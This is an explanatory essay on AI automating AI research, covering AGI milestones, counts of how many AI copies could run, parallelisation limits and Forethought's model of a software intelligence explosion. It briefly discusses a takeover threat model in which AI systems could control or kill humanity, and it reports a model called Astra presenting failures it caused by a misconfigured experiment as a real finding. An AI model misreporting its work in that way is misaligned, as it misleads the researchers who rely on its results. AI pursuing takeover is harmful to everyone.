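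Astra made a more worrying mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher could also set the limit too low, but a good one would be suspicious of a result like that.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two newer leading models and four others still didn't meet the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees. The October test had only 11 tasks, all from one small research institute, so it can't establish how models would do at, say, an insurance company. It is still strong evidence that they weren't yet drop-in workers at a place where nearly all the work happens on a computer and the staff know AI well.

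AI is also improving quickly on these tests. Astra's AutomationBench score was more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%. By early December, Google's Gemini 4 models led five of the test's six business areas, with scores from 46% in customer support to 68% in marketing and operations. Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered keeps a test challenging, but the score could then stay flat even as AI took over more of the work.

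### Physical work and a self-sufficient AI population

Like the definition in OpenAI's charter, the remote-worker definition has the advantage that employers could see whether AI met it. But in practice, it's hard to separate what AI can do from how widely companies adopt it. An AI may fail at a job because the company never wrote down its procedures, or because a safety filter blocks ordinary steps. On AutomationBench, an older model had to handle about 40% of Fable 5.1's tasks because of such filters. These obstacles make it harder to replace workers, but they don't show that the model lacks the skill. Companies could also remove some of them quickly, and AI's effect on jobs would then grow even if the models didn't improve.

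The definition also leaves out physical work, and Mollick adds that most jobs involve dealing with people or things away from the computer. AI could do every remote job, and the economy would still depend on people to repair power lines.

In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, proposed a milestone that includes such work. She calls it a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

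At first the AIs might make more copies just by writing more efficient software. Eventually they would need more hardware, so robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up the buildings and power stations to run them. The AIs would also have to repair whatever wore out. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

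Cotra's milestone explicitly depends on deployment. If AI could run power stations but people still ran all of them, the AI population wouldn't be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to. Anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about the future, not just about what a word means. The milestone also avoids arguments over whether the threshold should be 50% or 95% of jobs, although Cotra expects a period when nobody will be sure how replaceable the last few human workers are.

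Self-sufficiency is also closely tied to the danger Cotra worries about, since AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain their own hardware would destroy themselves too. But it would be a poor warning sign. Cotra points out that AI might take control while still relying on people for physical tasks, and that nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

### AI research may come first

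The argument that copies could speed up AI research doesn't require the AI to be self-sufficient, since people could go on running the power stations and chip factories. Even METR's definition is stricter than necessary, because the AI only has to be good at AI research.

AI research will probably be among the first jobs to be automated. Nearly all of it happens on a computer, software can score many of the results, and the companies that build the models understand it better than any other kind of work and gain the most from automating it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that in the summer of 2026 Fable wrote a kernel, a program that controls how a chip carries out a calculation. Faster kernels let a company do more computation on the chips it has. Fable's ran 18.7 times as fast as an already optimised baseline, while the best earlier result Clark lists from another model, Claude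 Opus 4.8, was 14.4 times.

Astra's botched pilot experiment was also AI research, but a program couldn't have scored it as easily. On this evidence, models are much better at the parts of the job with a measurable result than at deciding what to test and whether to believe the answer. Even before one system can do both, a company can have copies of a model write the code while its human researchers choose the experiments and check the findings. How much that speeds up research depends partly on how many copies the company can run.

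## How many copies could run, and how much research they could do

To start the loop of self-improvement, an AI only has to do the work of an AI company's researchers and engineers: reading results, proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the outcome. Davidson and colleagues use the automation of this work as their central example of the software loop. Hardware loops would require more. To design better chips, AI would also have to do the research of semiconductor companies, which often depends on specialised knowledge that researchers learn through apprenticeship. To make more chips, robots would have to build and run the factories.

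If an AI can do AI research, the number of copies that could run at once is the available computing power divided by the computing power each copy needs. Published estimates range from thousands to billions.

### Published counts

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if training took 10³⁰ operations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same number of operations would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year.

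Aschenbrenner suggested in *Situational Awareness* that companies with AGI could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million people, and soon afterwards run them at more than ten times human speed. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long). He also expected better software to keep the price per token roughly flat as models grew. Later in 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies running on the chips that had trained the model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

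*Counting AGIs*, a forum analysis that discusses Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's estimates, tries four methods of its own. For a model trained around 2030, they give:

- 8,000 to 90,000 copies, if the cost of running a model rises in step with the cost of training it;
- 20 million to 225 million, from the number of chips a company might have and how fast they could run the model;
- 22 million, if each copy needs as much computation as a human brain, which the analysis takes to be 10¹⁵ operations a second;
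- 6 billion, if the cost per token stays flat.

More recent counts start from real chips. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* used press reports to estimate how many tokens OpenAI's chips could produce in a day, then divided by the number of tokens a day of human work would take. A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents could run worldwide, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. It projected shipments of the high-bandwidth memory that limits chip production, converted them into a number of chips, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid AI progress, is the only one of these to count just the copies that a company would assign to research.

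| Count | Chips | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2022) | Those that trained the first human-level AI | A copy running for a year | Several hundred million |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Companies' chips when AGI arrives | A person thinking 100 tokens a minute | Perhaps 100 million |
| Amodei (2024) | A training cluster of about 2027 | A copy at 10–100 times human speed | Millions |
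| *Counting AGIs* | A training cluster, various years | Several measures | Tens of thousands to hundreds of millions |
| Epoch AI (2025) | OpenAI's chips for running models | A worker, on tasks AI can do | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Li and Bye (2026) | World supply, 2025 to 2027 | A session running nonstop | 33–171 million with the best models; 1.9 billion with a cheap one |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's, end of 2027 | A superintelligent copy at 50 times human speed | 1 million |

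Much of the disagreement is over what counts as one worker. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate compares several units on about the same chips. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day come to 80 million workers when compared with the speed of human thought, but 2.4 million to 24 million when compared with the tokens GPT-5 needed for an hour's worth of human work. Dividing the computing power by that of a human brain gives about 100,000. Epoch AI combined the first two methods to get 7 million, but warned that this didn't mean OpenAI could do 7 million people's jobs, because AI still couldn't do many of the tasks in them.

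The counts also differ in whose chips they include. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* objected that a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid everyone else for rented chips, so its copies would soon run on most of the world's computing power. The reply was that other customers hold long contracts and that the money takes time to arrive. Both could be right, with these delays limiting the number of copies for the first few months before the company gets most of the computing power.

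A single company could run only a fraction of the world total. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If each had a third of that share at the end of 2027, one company could run about 2 million to 17 million agents on the best current models. If it used 6% of its chips for research, as AI 2027 assumes, it would have 130,000 to a million artificial researchers. These figures assume today's models running on 2027 chips, and a better model might need more computing power per copy.

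### Deriving a count from a training run

We can roughly estimate how many copies a company could run without knowing how many chips it owns or how large its model is. In a standard "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, two to run the model and about four to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

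Let *N* be the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *T* the length of the training run in seconds.

1. The whole training run takes 6*ND* operations, so the cluster performs 6*ND*/*T* operations a second.
2. A finished model needs 2*N* operations to process a token.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 3*D*/*T* tokens a second.

The number of tokens the training cluster can process per second doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes more compute to run but also needs a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time. Suppose the company trained its model on 20 trillion tokens over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model, the cluster can run it at 3 × 20 trillion / 8.64 million, or about 7 million tokens a second. If a human researcher's thinking, reading and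 writing amount to 10 tokens a second, that is as many tokens as about 700,000 researchers.

Ten tokens a second is 450 words a minute, a little above the 380 that Epoch AI uses for the speed of human thought. At Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 tokens a minute, the same cluster would be equivalent to more than 4 million people.

The formula also explains the lowest estimate in *Counting AGIs*, 8,000 to 90,000 copies. *Counting AGIs* took the ratio of the compute used to train GPT-3 to the compute needed to run it for one token, and applied that ratio to a future AGI. The ratio is about 900 billion, three times the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on. So the estimate assumes, apparently by accident, that an AGI of around 2030 will train on as little text as GPT-3 did in 2020. With 20 trillion training tokens, the same method gives about 67 times as many copies.

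A shorter training run raises the number of copies that could run. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* notes that one Nvidia H100 chip can produce about 2,000 tokens a second and that Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on about 24,000 of them. Together, those chips could produce about 48 million tokens a second, enough for nearly 5 million workers. The model was small for such a large cluster, so training it would have taken less than 100 days.

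### What brings the number down

Chips are usually less productive when they run a model than when they train it, but the starting figure of 700,000 assumes they are equally productive. To generate text, a chip has to keep fetching the model's weights from memory, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. In training, it can process many tokens with each fetch. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate assumed that chips running models achieve only 5–30% of their maximum rate. If a cluster achieves 40% in training and 10% when it runs copies, the number of copies falls to a quarter of the starting figure, or about 174,000.

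This loss may be shrinking. Li (2026), in *Inference Performance Index*, measures chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their operations per second. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Long reasoning makes a bigger difference. At 10 tokens a second, an hour of human work is 36,000 tokens, but GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million on software tasks that took people an hour. The models now doing research may be near the upper end of that range. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* calculates from Anthropic's prices that the company's experimental automated researchers, which cost about $22 an hour each, each used at most about a million tokens an hour.

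The company also needs chips for its customers and for experiments. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that competition for computing power will raise the price of the best models, so the company would lose more sales revenue for each chip it used to run AI researchers. Suppose it can spare a fifth of the cluster for them. That means fewer copies, but each can work all 168 hours of the week, compared with about 40 for a person.

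| Adjustment | Assumption | Equivalent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 tokens a second each | 694,000 |
| Lower utilisation | A quarter of the training rate | 174,000 |
| Long reasoning | 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work | 6,250 to 62,500 |
| Other uses of the chips | A fifth of the cluster is free | 1,250 to 12,500 |
| No nights or weekends off | 168 hours a week, not 40 | 5,250 to 52,500 |

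Fairly unfavourable assumptions cut the estimate by a factor of between 13 and 130, but that still leaves a large workforce. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000 in 2025, and many of those people weren't researchers. The company would probably also have more chips than the training cluster contains, and the price of running a model of fixed ability has been falling. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023.

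If the AI can do a skilled researcher's job, a shortage of copies is unlikely to stop the loop. The weak point in these counts is the assumption that the AI's work is equivalent to a person's. GPT-5 used up to a million tokens per hour of human work on tasks it could do, but no number of tokens would have made it equivalent to a person on tasks it couldn't do.

### The parallelisation penalty

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles research output, because people duplicate each other's work, spend time in meetings, and wait for results they need before they can start. Economists often represent this parallelisation penalty with an exponent, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. If the number of researchers grows by a factor of *n*, research output grows by a factor of *n*^λ. With λ = 1, there is no penalty. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers produce twice as much, and a thousand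 times as many produce about 32 times as much. With λ = 0.3, a thousand times as many produce only about 8 times as much.

If a company with 1,000 human researchers adds between 5,250 and 52,500 equally good artificial ones, its research workforce becomes 6 to 54 times as large. With λ = 0.5, its research output becomes only 2.5 to 7.3 times as large. A tenfold error in the number of copies therefore changes the estimated output only about threefold, and errors in λ are more important than they seem.

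Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's result. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people do them at the same time, and combine the results.

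Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks that even with the exponent, the calculation overstates the speedup when the number of researchers is very large. With λ = 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast, so a year's progress would take 32 seconds. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, build it and test it, usually several times. Researchers can't try everything at once instead, because even a model with only one bit per parameter has far too many possible settings to store, let alone test.

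Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a field can absorb at any one time. Better "parallelisation technology", such as a simulator that lets many engineers test changes to a factory at once, raises the ceiling. What happens after AI research is automated then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it has no effect, and the usual models of an intelligence explosion still apply.
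- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself improves, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

The argument that some ceiling exists is persuasive, but nobody has measured where it is for AI research. It could be so high that it matters only once progress is already extremely fast. Trammell doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent an explosion or even delay one.

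### Speed and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation across many fields. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually create the other two.

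Running more copies leads towards the collective form, the one that suffers from the parallelisation penalty. Running a copy faster largely avoids this penalty. For example, a project might have 12 steps, each of which takes a researcher a month of thought and depends on the one before. A thousand copies working at human speed would still need about a year, while a single copy ten times as fast would need about five weeks.

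In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the same distinction to explain a tenfold labour uplift. Labour uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work, unaided, to match what they do with AI. An uplift of ten is much better than giving every researcher nine colleagues. It is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, and could read, type and talk ten times as fast. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have given Anthropic such a speedup.

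A company with a fixed stock of chips can run fewer copies at higher speed. The 7 million tokens a second could support 700,000 copies at human speed, or 7,000 copies at 100 times human speed. With λ = 0.5, the smaller, faster group would do ten times as much research, because the extra speed multiplies its output by 100 while the smaller number of copies divides it by only 10. In practice, some of that advantage would disappear, since chips are most efficient when they serve many copies at once. Specialised chips can reduce this loss, and AI 2027 predicts that companies will use them.

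Thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner, however. Parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, and more chips allow more experiments at once without necessarily shortening each one. Trammell treats this as a separate bottleneck from coordination. A very fast researcher would spend most of its time waiting unless it could find something useful to do in the meantime. (The objection that research needs computing power as well as researchers goes further than this.)

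Quality helps with both problems. Better judgement lets a researcher choose more informative experiments and so run fewer of them, and it adds no colleagues to coordinate with. A better researcher may also see an idea that a thousand ordinary ones would miss however long they worked, which makes quality the hardest of the three to convert into a number of workers. A count of copies will understate what AI researchers can do if they mainly become smarter after the first round of improvement, and overstate it if they stay at about human level while their numbers grow.

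### A workforce of identical minds

Every copy starts with the same skills, and the company can also give a new copy the notes, code and experiment records of one that has worked on the project for weeks. Trammell expects this to make artificial researchers much easier to coordinate than people, perhaps causing a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. Copies also presumably won't leave to start a competing company.

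What copies learn on the job transfers less completely. If one copy discovers that a method always fails, its weights don't change. The others benefit only if they read its notes or the company uses the discovery to train the next version. Ten thousand copies can generate far more notes than any one of them can read, so someone or something has to decide which lessons matter.

The main disadvantage is that copies share blind spots. Suppose each reviewer of an experiment has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If ten reviewers err independently, the chance that all of them miss it is about one in ten million. If they are ten copies that always miss the same flaws, the chance is still 20%. Real copies fall in between, because their outputs vary randomly and with their instructions.

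The same problem affects the search for ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and considers the similarity of current copies a severe limitation. It need not be permanent, because companies can train copies differently or let them learn from different experience. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually be more varied than human ones, since artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains. A company can also mix models from different developers, though it might not want to give a competitor's model access to its research.

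Variety also has drawbacks, because specialised copies share less and are harder to swap between tasks. It probably helps to have reviewers with different weaknesses when checking a long calculation, but converting a million lines of code to a new format mostly calls for every copy to work the same way.

### Teams of agents

Trammell cites agent teams, which Anthropic has been developing to coordinate many AI agents on one project, as an example of parallelisation technology. How well such a team works probably depends a lot on the task.

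Suppose fifty agents work nonstop for 30 days to turn a long published proof into a form that a computer can check. They would put in 36,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work for one person, but the result would be useful only if their pieces fitted together exactly.

This kind of mathematics should suit teams of agents unusually well. A long proof breaks up into smaller, exactly worded statements called lemmas, so one agent can use a lemma while another is still proving it, which removes a lot of the waiting. A proof-checking program accepts or rejects each piece, so agents don't have to trust each other's work, and the program can catch errors that the agents would all miss. If two agents prove the same lemma, they waste only some computing power. The agents can also follow the published proof.

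Some AI research is like this, such as making a program run faster without changing its output, but much of the rest has no equivalent of the proof checker. When Astra set the wrong output limit in Epoch AI's pilot experiment and reported the resulting failures as a discovery, no software check rejected the conclusion. A second copy of Astra might well have accepted it. Research ideas are also harder to work on separately than lemmas, because two changes that each improve a model may not work together, and finding out takes another experiment.

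To measure the parallelisation penalty for agents, researchers would have to give teams of different sizes the same problem. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to speed up the training of a small language model, and measuring their progress. If going from 1,000 agents to 2,000 produced 41% more progress, λ would be about 0.5 in that range. If it produced no extra progress, the group would have reached the ceiling for its current tools, and researchers could test whether better ways of coordinating the agents raised that ceiling.

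## Forethought's model of AI improving its own software

Thousands of capable AI researchers would speed up AI progress, but that progress wouldn't necessarily keep getting faster. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers would also use up the easiest discoveries, so each further improvement would take more work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson model both effects to find out which is stronger in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of very advanced AI.

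Eth and Davidson's model starts when AI can do all of a company's software research, and it assumes that the company gets no more chips. They don't expect this, but they hold hardware fixed to find out how much AI could improve through software alone.

### A toy model

Eth and Davidson begin with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

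Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, three times as many as the first. Two researchers need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the work triples while the workforce only doubles.

If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes 75% as long. The first takes two months, the second 1.5 months and the third about five weeks. Infinitely many doublings would take only eight months in total (2 / (1 − 0.75)). Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so some limit would have to slow or stop the doublings before then.

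The boundary between these cases is where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Twice as many researchers then finish each doubling in the same time as the one before, so efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate.

### The returns to research

The number *r* determines which case applies. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Eth and Davidson's measure of efficiency includes improvements in ability as well as in running costs. A change counts as one doubling if it increases AI's research productivity as much as doubling the number of copies would.

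The time each doubling takes follows from the definition:

1. Efficiency doubles *r* times when cumulative effort doubles, so for efficiency to double once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before.
3. Twice as many AI researchers are now doing that work, which halves the time.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

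The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time to become 1,000 times as efficient | Time to become a million times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | 91 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
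| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

When *r* is above 1, the times add up to a finite total of about 9.2 months for *r* = 1.2 and 3.4 months for *r* = 2. When *r* is below 1, the total has no upper bound.

Even if *r* is below 1, software could improve a lot in the first year. With *r* = 0.7, it would become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think leading AI systems might have been improving at about that rate when they wrote, including the gains from new chips. So if governments froze the supply of chips once AI could do AI research, AI might still improve at the old pace for about another year.

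The general version of the model comes from the economics of growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is efficiency, *I* is research input and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* is how quickly improvements become harder to find, *λ* is the parallelisation penalty, and *r* = *λ*/*β*. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *I* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). That rate rises over time if *λ* > *β*, or equivalently if *r* > 1.

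In this version, each doubling takes 2^(*λ*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. The toy model assumes that *λ* = 1. For a given *r*, a smaller *λ* doesn't change whether progress accelerates, but it makes any acceleration much more gradual. If *r* is 1.2 and *λ* is 0.3, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, instead of 89%. If the first doubling takes a month, all the doublings together take 29 months instead of nine.

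### Estimating r from human research

The same relationship should hold when people do the research, so researchers can estimate *r* from past data. If efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and effort doubles every 12.6 months, *r* is 12.6/9, or 1.4.

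Eth and Davidson put the most weight on image recognition. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to train a program to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Erdil and colleagues, who were at Epoch AI, measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers that involved both computer vision and deep learning. Their median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. They also estimated *r* for four other kinds of software.

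| Software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data a program needs to learn by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but none is for language models, which are the most relevant. Eth and Davidson report that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI put *r* for language models at least as high as for image recognition. More recently, Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Eth and Davidson are among that paper's 22 authors, so its favourable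 reading of the evidence isn't an independent check on theirs.

The image-recognition estimate measures the efficiency of training, while the toy model requires the efficiency of running a trained system. This is probably a minor problem, because OpenAI found that the two improved at nearly the same rate in image recognition. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

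Measuring research effort is a bigger problem. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could count the people working on the leading computer chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count usually grows much faster, because it starts from a smaller base. This choice can change the conclusion. If the number of researchers who mattered for image recognition had doubled every six months rather than every 12.6, the same efficiency record would give *r* = 0.67, and progress would slow instead of accelerating.

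Erdil and colleagues also found that in many practical cases, no measure of research effort explained past progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. Researchers obviously affect progress, but when effort and efficiency both rise fairly smoothly for a decade, many different relationships between them fit the data about equally well. Sudden jumps make the true relationship even harder to estimate. The chess program Stockfish improved sharply in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, and a short record may contain only one such event.

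These weaknesses mean that the data can't establish whether *r* is above or below 1, though they don't obviously bias the estimates in one direction.

### When past gains relied on more compute

Researchers were getting more computing power throughout the period these estimates cover. This let them run more experiments each year and try methods that only work in large models. If much of their progress came from the extra computing power, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and *r* would be lower on a fixed stock of chips.

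Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a model the size of GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Even so, Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2, and gave a 30–60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if hardware stayed fixed and people didn't intervene.

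Gains from methods that need large models are harder to replace. In a later essay, Forethought accepts that software progress might have been half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve *r*, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, for example, would put them all below 1.

Davidson and Houlden had already made a reduction nearly that large in Forethought's follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from the image-recognition estimate and adjusted it five times.

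| Reason for adjustment | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Better prompting, fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find methods that need larger amounts of hardware | 1.7 |
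| By 2030, researchers will have found many of the easier improvements | 1.2 |

For the fourth adjustment, Forethought multiplied by 9/16, the ratio of two findings on how long image-recognition efficiency took to double. Epoch AI had found 9 months, and OpenAI had found 16 months using a method that held the level of ability fixed.

The result is close to the starting estimate only because large increases and reductions nearly cancel out. The first adjustment alone could determine whether progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden doubled *r* because small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. With the other adjustments unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would give a final estimate of about 1.0, the threshold for acceleration, while 2.5 would give 1.5.

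Forethought's range for *r*, from 0.4 to 3.6, reflects this uncertainty better than the median of 1.2 does. They think there is about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate at first after the initial speed-up.

### The initial speed-up

The size and speed of an explosion depend on whether progress accelerates and on how much faster research becomes when AI first takes it over. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. They would do 900 times as much thinking but make far less than 900 times as much progress, because of the parallelisation penalty and because they would have to share the compute for experiments.

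Davidson and Houlden estimated the speed-up in several ways. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed that this much extra labour would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, they converted that mean into a tenfold speed-up in software progress. When the same researchers estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs, the result was a 28-fold speed-up. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up.

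Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up, with a median of 8. The median is fairly low partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. Forethought also assumed that software had recently been doubling every three months, counting gains in ability, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to about 11 days.

### How far software could improve

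The times in the table for *r* above 1 assume that *r* stays constant. It must eventually fall, because there is a limit to how much software can improve on given hardware. No software could make a pocket calculator think like an expert, for example. Davidson and Houlden model this by subtracting the same amount from *r* each time software doubles, so that *r* reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

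Forethought's researchers estimate that training efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after AI takes over the research. They start by comparing AI with the human brain, which performs roughly 10²⁴ operations while a person grows up and learns. If the first AI to automate AI research took 10²⁸ operations to train, matching human efficiency would be an improvement of four orders of magnitude. They allow for a range of two to six for this step.

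Davidson and Houlden estimated another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement beyond human learning. People don't live long enough to get as much experience as a brain of that size could use, and they spend most of their lives learning things unrelated to AI research. AI could also have better teaching material, and its learning methods wouldn't have to work in living cells. They guessed a factor for each advantage, such as 3 to 300 for better material. The factors multiplied to as much as 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 10 because some of the gains might overlap.

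Forethought acknowledges that this is the weakest part of its model. The largest gain in training efficiency it cites from past data is a factor of 100 over three years, for models as good as GPT-2. Even the low end of its range is 10,000 times larger than that.

In the middle of their range, software starts with *r* = 1.2 and can improve by 11 orders of magnitude before reaching its limit. If *r* falls in a straight line, progress accelerates for a sixth of that distance, or a little less than two orders of magnitude, until *r* reaches 1 and progress starts to slow. Returns could also get worse much sooner than this, or stay high until software is very close to the limit.

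### Results

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, each time drawing the parameter values at random from their ranges. They measured the results in years of AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20%, and doesn't have much confidence in the exact numbers. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. At the old pace, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in that time, and all of that growth would have to come from software if the number of chips stayed fixed.

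The three-year result depends little on whether progress accelerates. Software accounted for half of past progress, so if software progress sped up eightfold and then held steady, it would produce four years of overall progress in a year. Someone who thinks *r* is about 1 could therefore still expect three years of progress in one. Ten years in one would require software progress to average 20 times its old pace, which takes either a very large initial speed-up or a long period of acceleration.

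Davidson and Houlden also tested a version in which AI takes over research gradually, speeding up progress along the way. The chance of at least three years' progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of at least ten years' progress rose to 32%. They attribute the rise to this version starting earlier, which gives it higher values of *r* and a greater distance to the limit.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. Davidson and Houlden's model predicts a slower acceleration because *r* starts falling immediately. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of *r* require data on how AI companies divide their spending between human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Companies could provide these figures before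 AI takes over all the research.

### Training runs take months

AI researchers might find improvements every day, but a company can't use some of them until it has trained a new model. If training kept taking about three months, the company could train only four generations a year, however quickly its AI researchers had ideas.

Even this would not rule out three years of progress in one year, because each generation would only need to be trained 5.6 times as efficiently as the last (5.6⁴ is about 1,000). Ten years of progress in one year would require a factor of 316 per generation, which is much less plausible.

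Eth and Davidson expect training runs to get shorter. If researchers made training 30 times as efficient, a company could make each run three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. Companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, for example with more fine-tuning or better tools.

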